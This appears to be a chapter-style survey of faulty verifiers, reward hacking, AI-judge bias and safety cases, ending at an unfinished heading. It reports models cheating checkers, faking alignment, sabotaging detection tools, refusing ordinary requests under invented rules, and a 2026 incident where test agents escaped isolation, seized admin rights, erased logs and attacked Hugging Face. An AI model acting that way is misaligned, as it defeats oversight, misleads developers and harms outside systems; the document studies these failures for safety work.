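In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and deliberately corrupted the test results. With probability p, they inverted every result in a group of answers to one prompt. Up to p = 20%, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training with clean results.

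Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so if a fraction p of groups is inverted, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20% noise, it is 60% of the correct value and keeps the correct sign. The test set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a real loss. Flipping 10% of individual answers or tests, instead of whole groups, lowered the best scores by about 3 to 5 points in a handful of runs.

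Earlier work had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of those supposedly wrong answers were right, and removed them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 9 points lower on a standard maths test than one trained on correct keys. When half the keys were wrong, none of five improved algorithms did noticeably better than plain GRPO, including Cai and colleagues' version that needs only the false-reject rate.

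The model itself had produced the wrong answers in the keys, so they were mistakes it was already inclined to make. A model trained on them received high rewards for repeating its own errors and explored less. Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with ordinary human mistakes. They corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and five models trained on the uncorrected version did 5% to 12% worse.

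The papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, and state that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots. A wrong answer key, by contrast, gives the same wrong reward every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning, persistent errors that a model can't deliberately trigger gradually reduce accuracy, and those it can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. They add that most of the tasks studied are mathematical, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

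*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether noise changes the speed of learning or its end point. Random noise mainly changes the speed, as long as the checker's error rates, ρ₀ and ρ₁, sum to less than 1. The end point matters more for a safety case, and it depends on whether training can find an answer that reliably fools the checker.

### Lists in place of rules

Helff and colleagues study a checker with a fault that nobody planted for the experiment. Each task describes a set of trains and asks for a general rule that separates those going east from those going west, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". The checker applies the model's rule to the listed trains and accepts it if it gives the correct direction for every train. A model can therefore pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one, without finding a general rule.

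To detect this, the researchers rename all the trains and cars and check the same answer again, which exposes answers that list names instead of giving a genuine rule. GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, gave answers that passed only the original check on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. Models trained without RLVR never did, although the researchers had to presume which training each OpenAI model had received. Over 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini gave no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Among the open models, OLMo-3 32B gave none, while a successor with longer RLVR training gave 13.

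These comparisons can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in many ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the stricter checker that renames the trains. For the copy trained with the original checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until around step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the stricter one's levelled off, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10. A developer who stopped testing at step 200 would have missed it. No gap opened for the copy trained with the stricter checker. The experiment used one kind of task and one model size, but it shows that the reward alone can produce the shortcut.

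The fix was a better definition of success. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not have helped, because the original checker would still have rewarded the same lists.

### What the checker's own records can't show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when rewards rise while correctness falls. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, so that its only mistakes are accepted errors. Let p be the share of answers it accepts, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q), and over a short stretch of training it changes by

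(1 − q) × (change in p) − p × (change in q)

The share of correct answers falls when the second term exceeds the first. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the average reward goes up by 0.3, but the share of correct answers drops from 35% to 32%.

The reward treats correct answers and accepted errors alike, so it isn't obvious why q should rise at all. Moya and colleagues show that q grows exactly when

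L + q · B > 0

B measures how differently the policy's parameters affect accepted errors and correct answers. It is never negative and is multiplied by q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. L measures whether the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers.

For example, L is −1 and B is 2 for a policy with one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of answer, so q grows when more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. If 20% of all answers are correct and 40% are accepted errors, q grows but correctness still rises at first. If 10% are correct and 80% are accepted errors, correctness falls at once. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many answers, so L can be positive and q can grow even when errors are rare. In one of the paper's simulations, correctness kept rising when q started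 at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

Moya and colleagues prove that training records from the checker alone can't give a developer a reliable warning that it is accepting wrong answers. Two worlds could have the same prompts, checker and starting model, but with every accepted answer correct in the first and 30% of them wrong in the second. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the training records, including every answer, probability and gradient, have the same distribution. An alarm based on these records that goes off 80% of the time in the second world therefore also goes off 80% of the time in the first.

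It is possible to know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. Any method of identifying them will, in some scenario consistent with all the records, be wrong about a given answer at least half the time. Similarly, no adjustment to training that uses only these records can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. The same records also fit a scenario in which the correct answers and the errors are swapped, so an adjustment that would otherwise help does harm there. A KL penalty has the same limitation because it uses only the policy and the checker.

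The theorem allows any pattern of right and wrong among the accepted answers, however implausible. In practice, someone who reads a list of train names where a rule should be will notice the problem at once. But that reader is using knowledge of the task that the checker lacks, which makes the reading an audit in the theorem's terms. No number of extra labels from the checker could replace it, just as 10,000 ordinary comparisons could not replace an audit in the flattery example.

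### Audits during training

Moya and colleagues' method audits accepted answers during training and pushes the policy away from the errors it finds. A simple push could also make similar correct answers less likely, so the method removes the part of the push that would change the overall acceptance rate. With that rate fixed, any drop in the share of all answers that are accepted errors raises the share that are accepted and correct by the same amount.

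If the audits cover every kind of error the policy produces and the push is always strong enough, the share q of accepted answers that are wrong after training time t satisfies

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how well the correction can separate errors from correct answers, and D is the largest pressure towards errors from the ordinary reward. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, the limit falls from an initial 30% towards 10%. Doubling λ would lower the eventual limit to 5%. A developer couldn't easily calculate this limit before training, because D and κ depend on how training goes.

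They tried the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence by given rules, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong, so copying the hint was enough to pass. They first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check.

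| Training | Accepted errors audited | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audit correction | one in four | 95.2% |
| GRPO with audit correction | all | 97.2% |

Without audits, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training almost perfect. (Each audited share is of all accepted answers, right or wrong.)

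The result for auditing one in four accepted answers is more interesting than the result for auditing all of them, which amounts to having a perfect checker. But the test was a favourable case, because the errors all took one form and were common from the start, and the audits made no mistakes. If only one in a thousand accepted answers is wrong, a random audit of 100 will find no errors about 90% of the time. By the time the errors are common enough to find easily, the model may have learned them well.

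Egashira and colleagues tried a cruder audit, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one for some training steps. Doing this for a tenth of the steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required doing it for half of them. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so it could still exploit the faulty checker.

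Sampling theory helps in planning these audits. By the same arithmetic as for rare harms, finding no errors in 300 randomly drawn accepted answers would rule out an error rate above about 1%. This limit applies only to the policy as it was when audited, so the developer has to repeat the audit as training changes the answers, and correct for the number of audits. An auditor who has seen which prompts are hardest could sample more of those, because wrong passes are most likely there, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

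### Testing a checker before training

It would take less work to find a fault in the checker before the model learns to exploit it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to expose defects. Here the program is the checker, and the defects are cases where it accepts a wrong answer.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) ask whether such tests can predict what training will do. They built a task in which the true reward can be computed exactly, even for a model's explanations. A set of rules determines whether an action is allowed or blocked, based on ten facts about it. The model states the decision and cites the facts that determined it. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, a program can work out exactly which facts mattered.

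The true reward combines precision, the share of cited facts that were necessary, with recall, the share of necessary facts that the model cited. One of the faulty checkers tests only whether the cited facts are sufficient to determine the decision. If three facts are necessary, an explanation that cites exactly those three has a true score of 1. An explanation that cites those three and five others has a precision of 3/8 and a true score of 0.55, but the faulty checker gives both explanations full marks.

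The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each checker. With the checker that rewarded sufficiency, the reported score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more and more facts. Training on the true reward raised the true score to 0.871, so the task was learnable. A checker that scored only the decision caused a different failure. The model already got the decision right almost every time, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

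Before training, the researchers also measured each checker's selection error, or how often it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations. It was 0.504 for the checker that checked only decisions, no better than chance, and 0.208 for the one that rewarded sufficiency. The kind of failure that followed was predicted by selection error together with whether the checker tends to score too high or too low and how often its rewards are all the same. Selection error is more informative than an average error rate because training depends on which answer in a group scores higher.

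The researchers report limits to the prediction. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten replication runs, exceeding two standard errors in seven, but the size of the damage did not replicate. The test explanations also included padded ones, so someone had already thought of the trick that the model later found. No one can list every trick in advance for a checker that grades long pieces of software, and computing the test answers' true scores is the hard part. The study still shows a good use of statistics before training, because a few hundred well-chosen test pairs could reveal a fault that training on millions of rewards would reinforce.

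### When learned cheating spreads

So far, the harm from a faulty checker has been a model that is worse at its task, which the developer has a strong commercial reason to fix. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a harm that bears more directly on safety.

Researchers gave a pretrained model general knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tests, either through invented documents added to its training or through its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could pass their checks by cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its results also got worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, which the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with users who had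 malicious aims. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned. When given work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

According to the researchers, the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so training that strengthened cheating also strengthened the rest.

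Standard preference-based safety training then hid part of the problem. The model behaved well in evaluations that resembled chat but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. An auditor who sampled only conversations could have certified a low rate of harm with a narrow confidence interval, but that result would have held only for conversations. Adding more varied situations to the safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

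The experiment shows that this spread can happen in realistic training, but not how often, because the researchers chose tasks that were open to cheating and gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat. A model may also learn to cheat from another model's answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models learned from another model's worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

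In Anthropic's most surprising remedy, the researchers left the reward unchanged and told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. The checker made the same mistakes whether or not the model was told this, so estimating the checker's error rate could not have shown which model was safer. Only tests of how each model behaved outside the coding tasks could show that.

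## Preference labels written by AI models

No program can check whether an answer is kind or harmless. To spend less on human raters for these judgements, developers can use AI feedback, in which another language model compares the answers.

### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI*, an influential early version from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels about harm. They instead provided human guidance on harm through two sets of 16 short principles, one set for each stage of training, and a few worked examples.

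In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticised its answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. In the wifi example, the first answer recommended an app, and the revision called hacking an invasion of privacy. After up to four rounds of criticism and revision per prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

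In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model receives both, along with a principle for choosing between them, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label is the probability that the feedback model assigns to each answer. Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 of these comparisons about harm, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and otherwise followed ordinary RLHF.

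Crowdworkers found models trained on AI-written labels about harm less harmful than models trained on human ones. Part of that advantage may come from a change of instructions, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a refusal that gave reasons over an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had rewarded evasion. Training for too long led to over-optimisation, with scolding answers and stock phrases of reassurance. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the answers less extreme.

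### From principles to rubrics

Liu, Yu and colleagues from Meta and Yale write in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) that training on human or AI feedback remains the main method for tasks no program can check. The feedback comes from a reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. Some judges score answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular request that another model can write. Others reason at length before scoring, and the study cites a 2024 project that used such judges for safety training.

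Liu, Shi and Sun report in their statistical survey that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost, and that many systems keep some human supervision as a reference point. Papers like these describe methods but don't establish how many of the labels used to train any current commercial model come from AI.

### What a million cheap labels are worth

Let r_H be the reward that unlimited human comparisons would produce, and r_J the reward that unlimited comparisons by the judge would produce. If the developer fits r̂ to the judge's labels, its error has three parts:

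u − r̂ = (u − r_H) + (r_H − r_J) + (r_J − r̂)

The first part is the specification error of human labels, which remains even if the judge imitates people perfectly. The second is the judge's bias, which recurs in every label. The third is estimation error, which can be made very small by collecting many cheap labels.

Suppose a developer uses an AI judge to estimate how often people prefer a new version of a model to the old one. People prefer the new version 60% of the time, but the judge prefers it 65% of the time. The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance.

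| Labels | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 0 | 1.5 points | 0.00024 |
| 1,000,000 AI | 5 points | 0.05 points | 0.00250 |
| 96 human | 0 | 5 points | 0.00250 |

A million AI labels are therefore worth about as much as 96 human ones, and a billion would hardly be worth more. The judge's 95% interval runs from 64.9% to 65.1% and excludes the true rate. In general, a very large set of AI labels with bias b is worth about p(1 − p)/b² human labels, where p is the true rate. If the judge's bias were 1 point, the million AI labels would be worth about 2,400 human labels, which is more than the thousand human ones.

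The judge in this example still picks the right version, but a bias of 5 points can reverse the preference when people are almost evenly divided. Suppose people prefer a certain kind of answer 48% of the time and the judge prefers it 53% of the time. A sample of 1,000 human labels will correctly show that people prefer the alternative about nine times in ten, while a million AI labels will almost never show this. If the reference model gives this kind of answer half the time and τ = 0.1, a policy trained on the judge's preferences will give it 77% of the time, compared with 31% for one trained on people's preferences.

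### Correcting the judge with human labels

A small human sample can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(x̃_j) − (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)

The first sum runs over the N cases that only the judge has labelled, and f is the judge's label. The second runs over the n cases that people have labelled too, and y is the human label. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

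1.96 · √( Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N )

The method makes no assumption about how the judge works. It resembles the doubly robust estimator of Xu and colleagues, which also corrects a model's predictions with people's actual choices. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), an independent check, found that the method's confidence intervals and tests were valid, while those of an earlier method were valid only under very strong assumptions.

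In the example, suppose people label 1,000 comparisons and disagree with the judge on 150. The judge chose the new version in 100 of those and the old version in 50, so its estimated bias is 5 points and the corrected figure is 60%. The corrected figure has a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, a standard error of 1.2 points would take about 1,600 human labels, so the million AI labels have saved the developer about 600.

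The saving depends on how well the judge agrees with people. If the judge and people disagree on a quarter of the comparisons, the corrected estimate is no more precise than one based on the human labels alone. Human raters often disagree with one another that much, so for matters of taste even a good judge may add little.

The correction is also imprecise for rare harms. If 0.1% of answers are dangerous and the judge misses half of them, its estimate of the rate is 0.05 percentage points too low, but a correction based on 1,000 human labels has a standard error of 0.07 points.

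### Debiased preference training

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to training. Its first method takes the direct preference optimisation loss on the AI labels, then subtracts the average difference between the loss with the AI label and the loss with the human label, calculated on the pairs that people have also labelled. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the rest, the method reweights them to match the rest.

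They prove that the regret of the resulting policy is at most of order

(1/τε) · [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights) ]

where v measures the complexity of the set of possible policies and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. If ν is 10%, then 1,000 human labels reduce the second term as far as 10,000 would without a judge. But ε is a lower limit on the probability of any answer under the reference model. By the earlier count of two-token answers, ε can't exceed 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound shows how the error shrinks but says almost nothing about its size. A second method drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and is doubly robust, like that of Xu and colleagues.

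In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues imitated a biased judge by randomly flipping 40% of the labels in existing datasets, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the data. When the task was to write positive film reviews, ordinary training on the mixture produced a policy that beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. The corrected method reached 93.3%, and training on entirely correct labels reached 96.1%.

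However, random flips still leave the better answer ahead on average, while a biased judge repeats the same mistake. A more realistic test used a small language model as the judge and a larger one in place of people. The two agreed 62% of the time. On a dialogue task, the correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when all the labels came from the larger model. The main comparisons also leave out a policy trained only on the correctly labelled fifth, so they don't measure how much the AI labels contributed.

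### Why the human labels must come from the relevant cases

The correction assumes that the human-labelled cases resemble the rest, or that the developer can reweight them until they do. Judges' biases vary enough that this condition is hard to meet.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare the families' answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, and each judge saw every pairing in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. Answers received 6.7 points more support when the judge came from the same family (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

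Awuni and colleagues measured AI judges' bias towards their own model family by comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from Qwen's judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points, and the difference for Yi was just as large. The more obvious calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, misleadingly gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen's judge and none for Yi's, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The bias the researchers found didn't shrink when they added human judgements of quality to the analysis. About 61% of it disappeared once they accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge, which suggests that judges favour familiar writing.

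The order of the answers had a larger effect. Judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the two answers were swapped, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this bias, but turns every reversed verdict into a tie.

Other studies found different biases. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges from the Gemma and Llama families favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, that weaker Claude models hardly did, and that Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. A developer who measured Qwen's bias on general prompts and used the result to correct for bias in feedback on stories might therefore make the estimate worse.

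A judge's agreement with people can also drop sharply on cases that weren't used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to adjust its prompt, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

### When people cannot judge the work

The correction treats human labels as the truth, so it does not change the first part of the error, u − r_H. It can even undo an improvement. In the chatbot example, raters prefer flattery 60% of the time, though it serves them better only 45% of the time. A careful AI judge might prefer it 47% of the time. The correction would treat the 13-point difference from the raters as the judge's bias and move the estimate back to 60%.

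This limits the method in the cases where developers have the most reason to want AI feedback. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI supervision would help with systems that match or exceed human abilities. If raters miss the errors in a long proof or program, the developer can't tell from their labels whether an AI judge that disagrees with them is biased or has noticed something they missed. The developer would need an audit by experts with time to test the work.

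### Policies trained against a judge

Training also changes which cases are relevant, because the policy moves towards answers that the judge overrates. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied this with the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They treated the scores of a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true ones. They used about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges to imitate that model, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges.

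Judges that scored answers without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually got the top score from their own judge while their scores from the gold model fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Giving the largest judge rubrics written by the gold model raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

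Judges that reasoned first did not solve the problem, although gold scores kept rising. In all 100 answers the researchers inspected from one policy, it refused an ordinary request, justified the refusal with an invented rule and praised its own response. The same policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

A confidence interval around any of these scores would have supported the wrong conclusion, but a person who read ten answers would have rejected the policy. Human labels collected before training would not have helped, because the earlier answers didn't contain the trick.

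Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges trained worse policies than judges that answered immediately. Their result may differ from the Meta and Yale study's because the judges were trained differently. In the Meta and Yale study, reasoning judges lost their advantage when they had not been trained to copy the gold model's reasoning. The value of that advantage is doubtful, given what the successful policies wrote.

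Some failures may be predictable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a maths answer with a reference solution but sometimes accept an answer with no content. For each known flaw, they calculated how many rewarded answers it would produce per training step:

exposure = (answers per step) × (how often the policy writes such an answer) × (how often the judge accepts it)

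With their 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, so the policy should find the first trick sooner.

They ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. In 12 of them the policy exploited its judge, and each time the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have identified that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a judge would be exploited. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

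The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and rarely produced such answers by itself, so the researchers planted examples in its earlier training. Three runs without planted examples showed no exploitation. Exposure also covers only flaws that somebody has listed, and it predicts which flaw will be exploited first but not which will follow. Within those limits, the researchers could identify which flaw to repair first from a few thousand samples taken before training.

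### Principles that people can read

Bai and colleagues also argue that AI feedback makes the aims of training easier to inspect, because people can read 16 principles and object to one, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and summarise what they jointly reward. Anthropic's earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers, although the company didn't want an evasive assistant. When models trained with AI feedback became too accusatory, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this, and the behaviour seemed to improve. They chose the principles informally and argue that a wider group of people should develop future ones.

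This is an advantage over opaque preferences because it lets outsiders challenge the target itself, which more precise labels would not improve. But outsiders can't tell from the written principles alone how the judge will apply them. Liu, Yu and colleagues had already included rules against manipulative answers in the judge's instructions. After they found the false refusals, they rewrote the instructions to target them, and the gold model still gave the refusals high scores.

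A written principle makes the judge easier to audit. People could check 400 of its labels and record whether each one follows the principle. If 40 don't, the error rate is 10%, give or take 3 points. People can then debate separately whether the principle is a good one. When a rater gives only a preference, an auditor can't tell whether the rater applied a standard badly or the standard itself was bad.

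## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, and the safety cases proposed after it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A program scored the test without using the preferences of raters or AI judges. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, gives the results of six days' work on OpenAI's premises by researchers from two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research.

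### A test that some agents could not pass

Each agent in the test, ExploitGym, is given a known weakness in a program and must produce a working attack on it. The agent proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data it could not otherwise read. OpenAI switched off its production safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Agents running on the internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

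OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 joined the attack, which reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

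The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

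Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Ordinary statistics could have helped here. If a model had even a 1% chance of solving a task, 300 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so a long run of failures is good evidence that a task is broken or far too hard. The developer could set such tasks aside first, though someone would still have to find out which problem each one had.

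### Whether better preference estimates would have helped

The main error was specification error. The scorer could check a flag but not whether an agent had stayed within its task, and collecting more scores would not have fixed that.

OpenAI found the same fault in the training of the models involved. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface didn't allow. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI also reviewed past training runs and found that cheating and probing of systems outside the task both became more common as training went on.

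Better estimates of human preferences are somewhat relevant to the remedy. OpenAI plans to add "alignment reward models" to reinforcement learning, which would penalise unsafe behaviour while a program continues to reward success. It also says that unsafe behaviour is hard to delimit, because people often want an agent to find shortcuts. Comparisons by human raters could help show which shortcuts are acceptable, and the uncertainty methods from the earlier sections would apply to a model fitted to those comparisons.

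How much such a penalty achieves depends on how often it catches cheating. Let an honest attempt pass with probability h and a cheating attempt with probability g. If the reward model detects cheating with probability s and then subtracts c from the reward, cheating still pays when

g − s · c > h

If g = 0.9, s = 0.3 and c = 1.5, the expected reward for cheating is 0.45. That is less than the expected reward for honest work on a task the model can solve half the time, but more than the zero it would get for honest work on an impossible task. The penalty c would have to exceed 3 to discourage cheating on the impossible task. A developer can estimate s by auditing a sample of runs, but training can also lower s, because a policy gets more reward if its cheating is harder to detect. OpenAI did find agents trying to erase or alter records of their actions.

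### What remains unknown about the training

Neither report establishes why the models behaved this way. OpenAI's evidence consists of trends and examples from training. Models become more capable during training, so a rise in successful cheating might reflect greater ability as well as a stronger tendency to cheat.

OpenAI suggests several possible causes. Training had rewarded cheating, and it had also rewarded agents for working together through an official tool, which OpenAI thinks carried over to unofficial channels. During some of the internal model's training, agents could already reach the internet and leave each other messages by unintended routes. During the test, agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of a model that differ in only one of them, as Helff and colleagues did with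 their two checkers.

METR could not answer the question either. OpenAI limited its investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. About a month before the two reports appeared, METR had called for investigations, ideally by independent researchers, of how the "motives" behind such incidents arise from training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

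### Which claims in a safety case are statistical

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for arguments covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before frontier training runs continue.

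The emphasis on training matters because the attack happened in a research environment, which a safety case for the released product would not have covered. That environment lacked OpenAI's production software and instructions, which OpenAI found could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym.

The table shows the kind of claim each part of such a case might make.

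| Part of the case | Possible claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model attempts a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | A failure rate from sampled runs |
| Monitoring | Monitors miss fewer than 5% of attempts, and staff stop the rest in time | A miss rate on known attempts, and a record of responses |
| Containment | An attempt that nobody stops can't reach outside systems | Mainly engineering and attacks by testers |
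| All of them | The tests resemble the training run | A comparison of the two settings |

Failure rates and miss rates are the most clearly statistical claims, but the incident shows how easy they are to miscalculate. The rule that about 3/p clean trials rule out a failure rate of p holds only if the trials are independent. The 700 agents in the attack had shared methods and persuaded one another to join, so they are closer to one failure than to 700. Similarly, 3,000 agents that behave well in a single batch may provide little evidence about the next batch. To rule out an incident rate of one batch in a hundred, a developer would need about 300 independent batches without an incident.

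Estimating a monitor's miss rate requires examples of the behavior it is supposed to catch. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of attempts, a monitor must catch 59 out of 59 independent attempts. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing the monitor on an incident it had already studied. Even if the test had been fair, one success would be compatible with a miss rate of 95% at the same confidence level.

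A monitor is also only useful if somebody acts on its alarm. On 27 June a security tool detected unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run, and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts but staff stop only 60% of those it catches, 43% of all attempts go ahead.

Containment is harder to express as a rate because capable agents search for a way out. The agents in July found flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. A thousand runs that stay contained are weak evidence that the next one will, since an agent could find a new flaw and share it.

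Multiplying the failure rates of the layers gives the chance of harm only if the layers fail independently. If the model attempts a forbidden action in 1 run in 1,000, the monitor misses 5% of attempts and containment fails 1% of the time, multiplying gives a chance of 1 in 2 million per run. But a model capable of escaping may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses 60% of such a model's attempts and containment fails for half of those, the chance is 3 in 10,000, 600 times higher. OpenAI recommends controls that are independent of one another, and a safety case would need evidence that they are.

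### An interval for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

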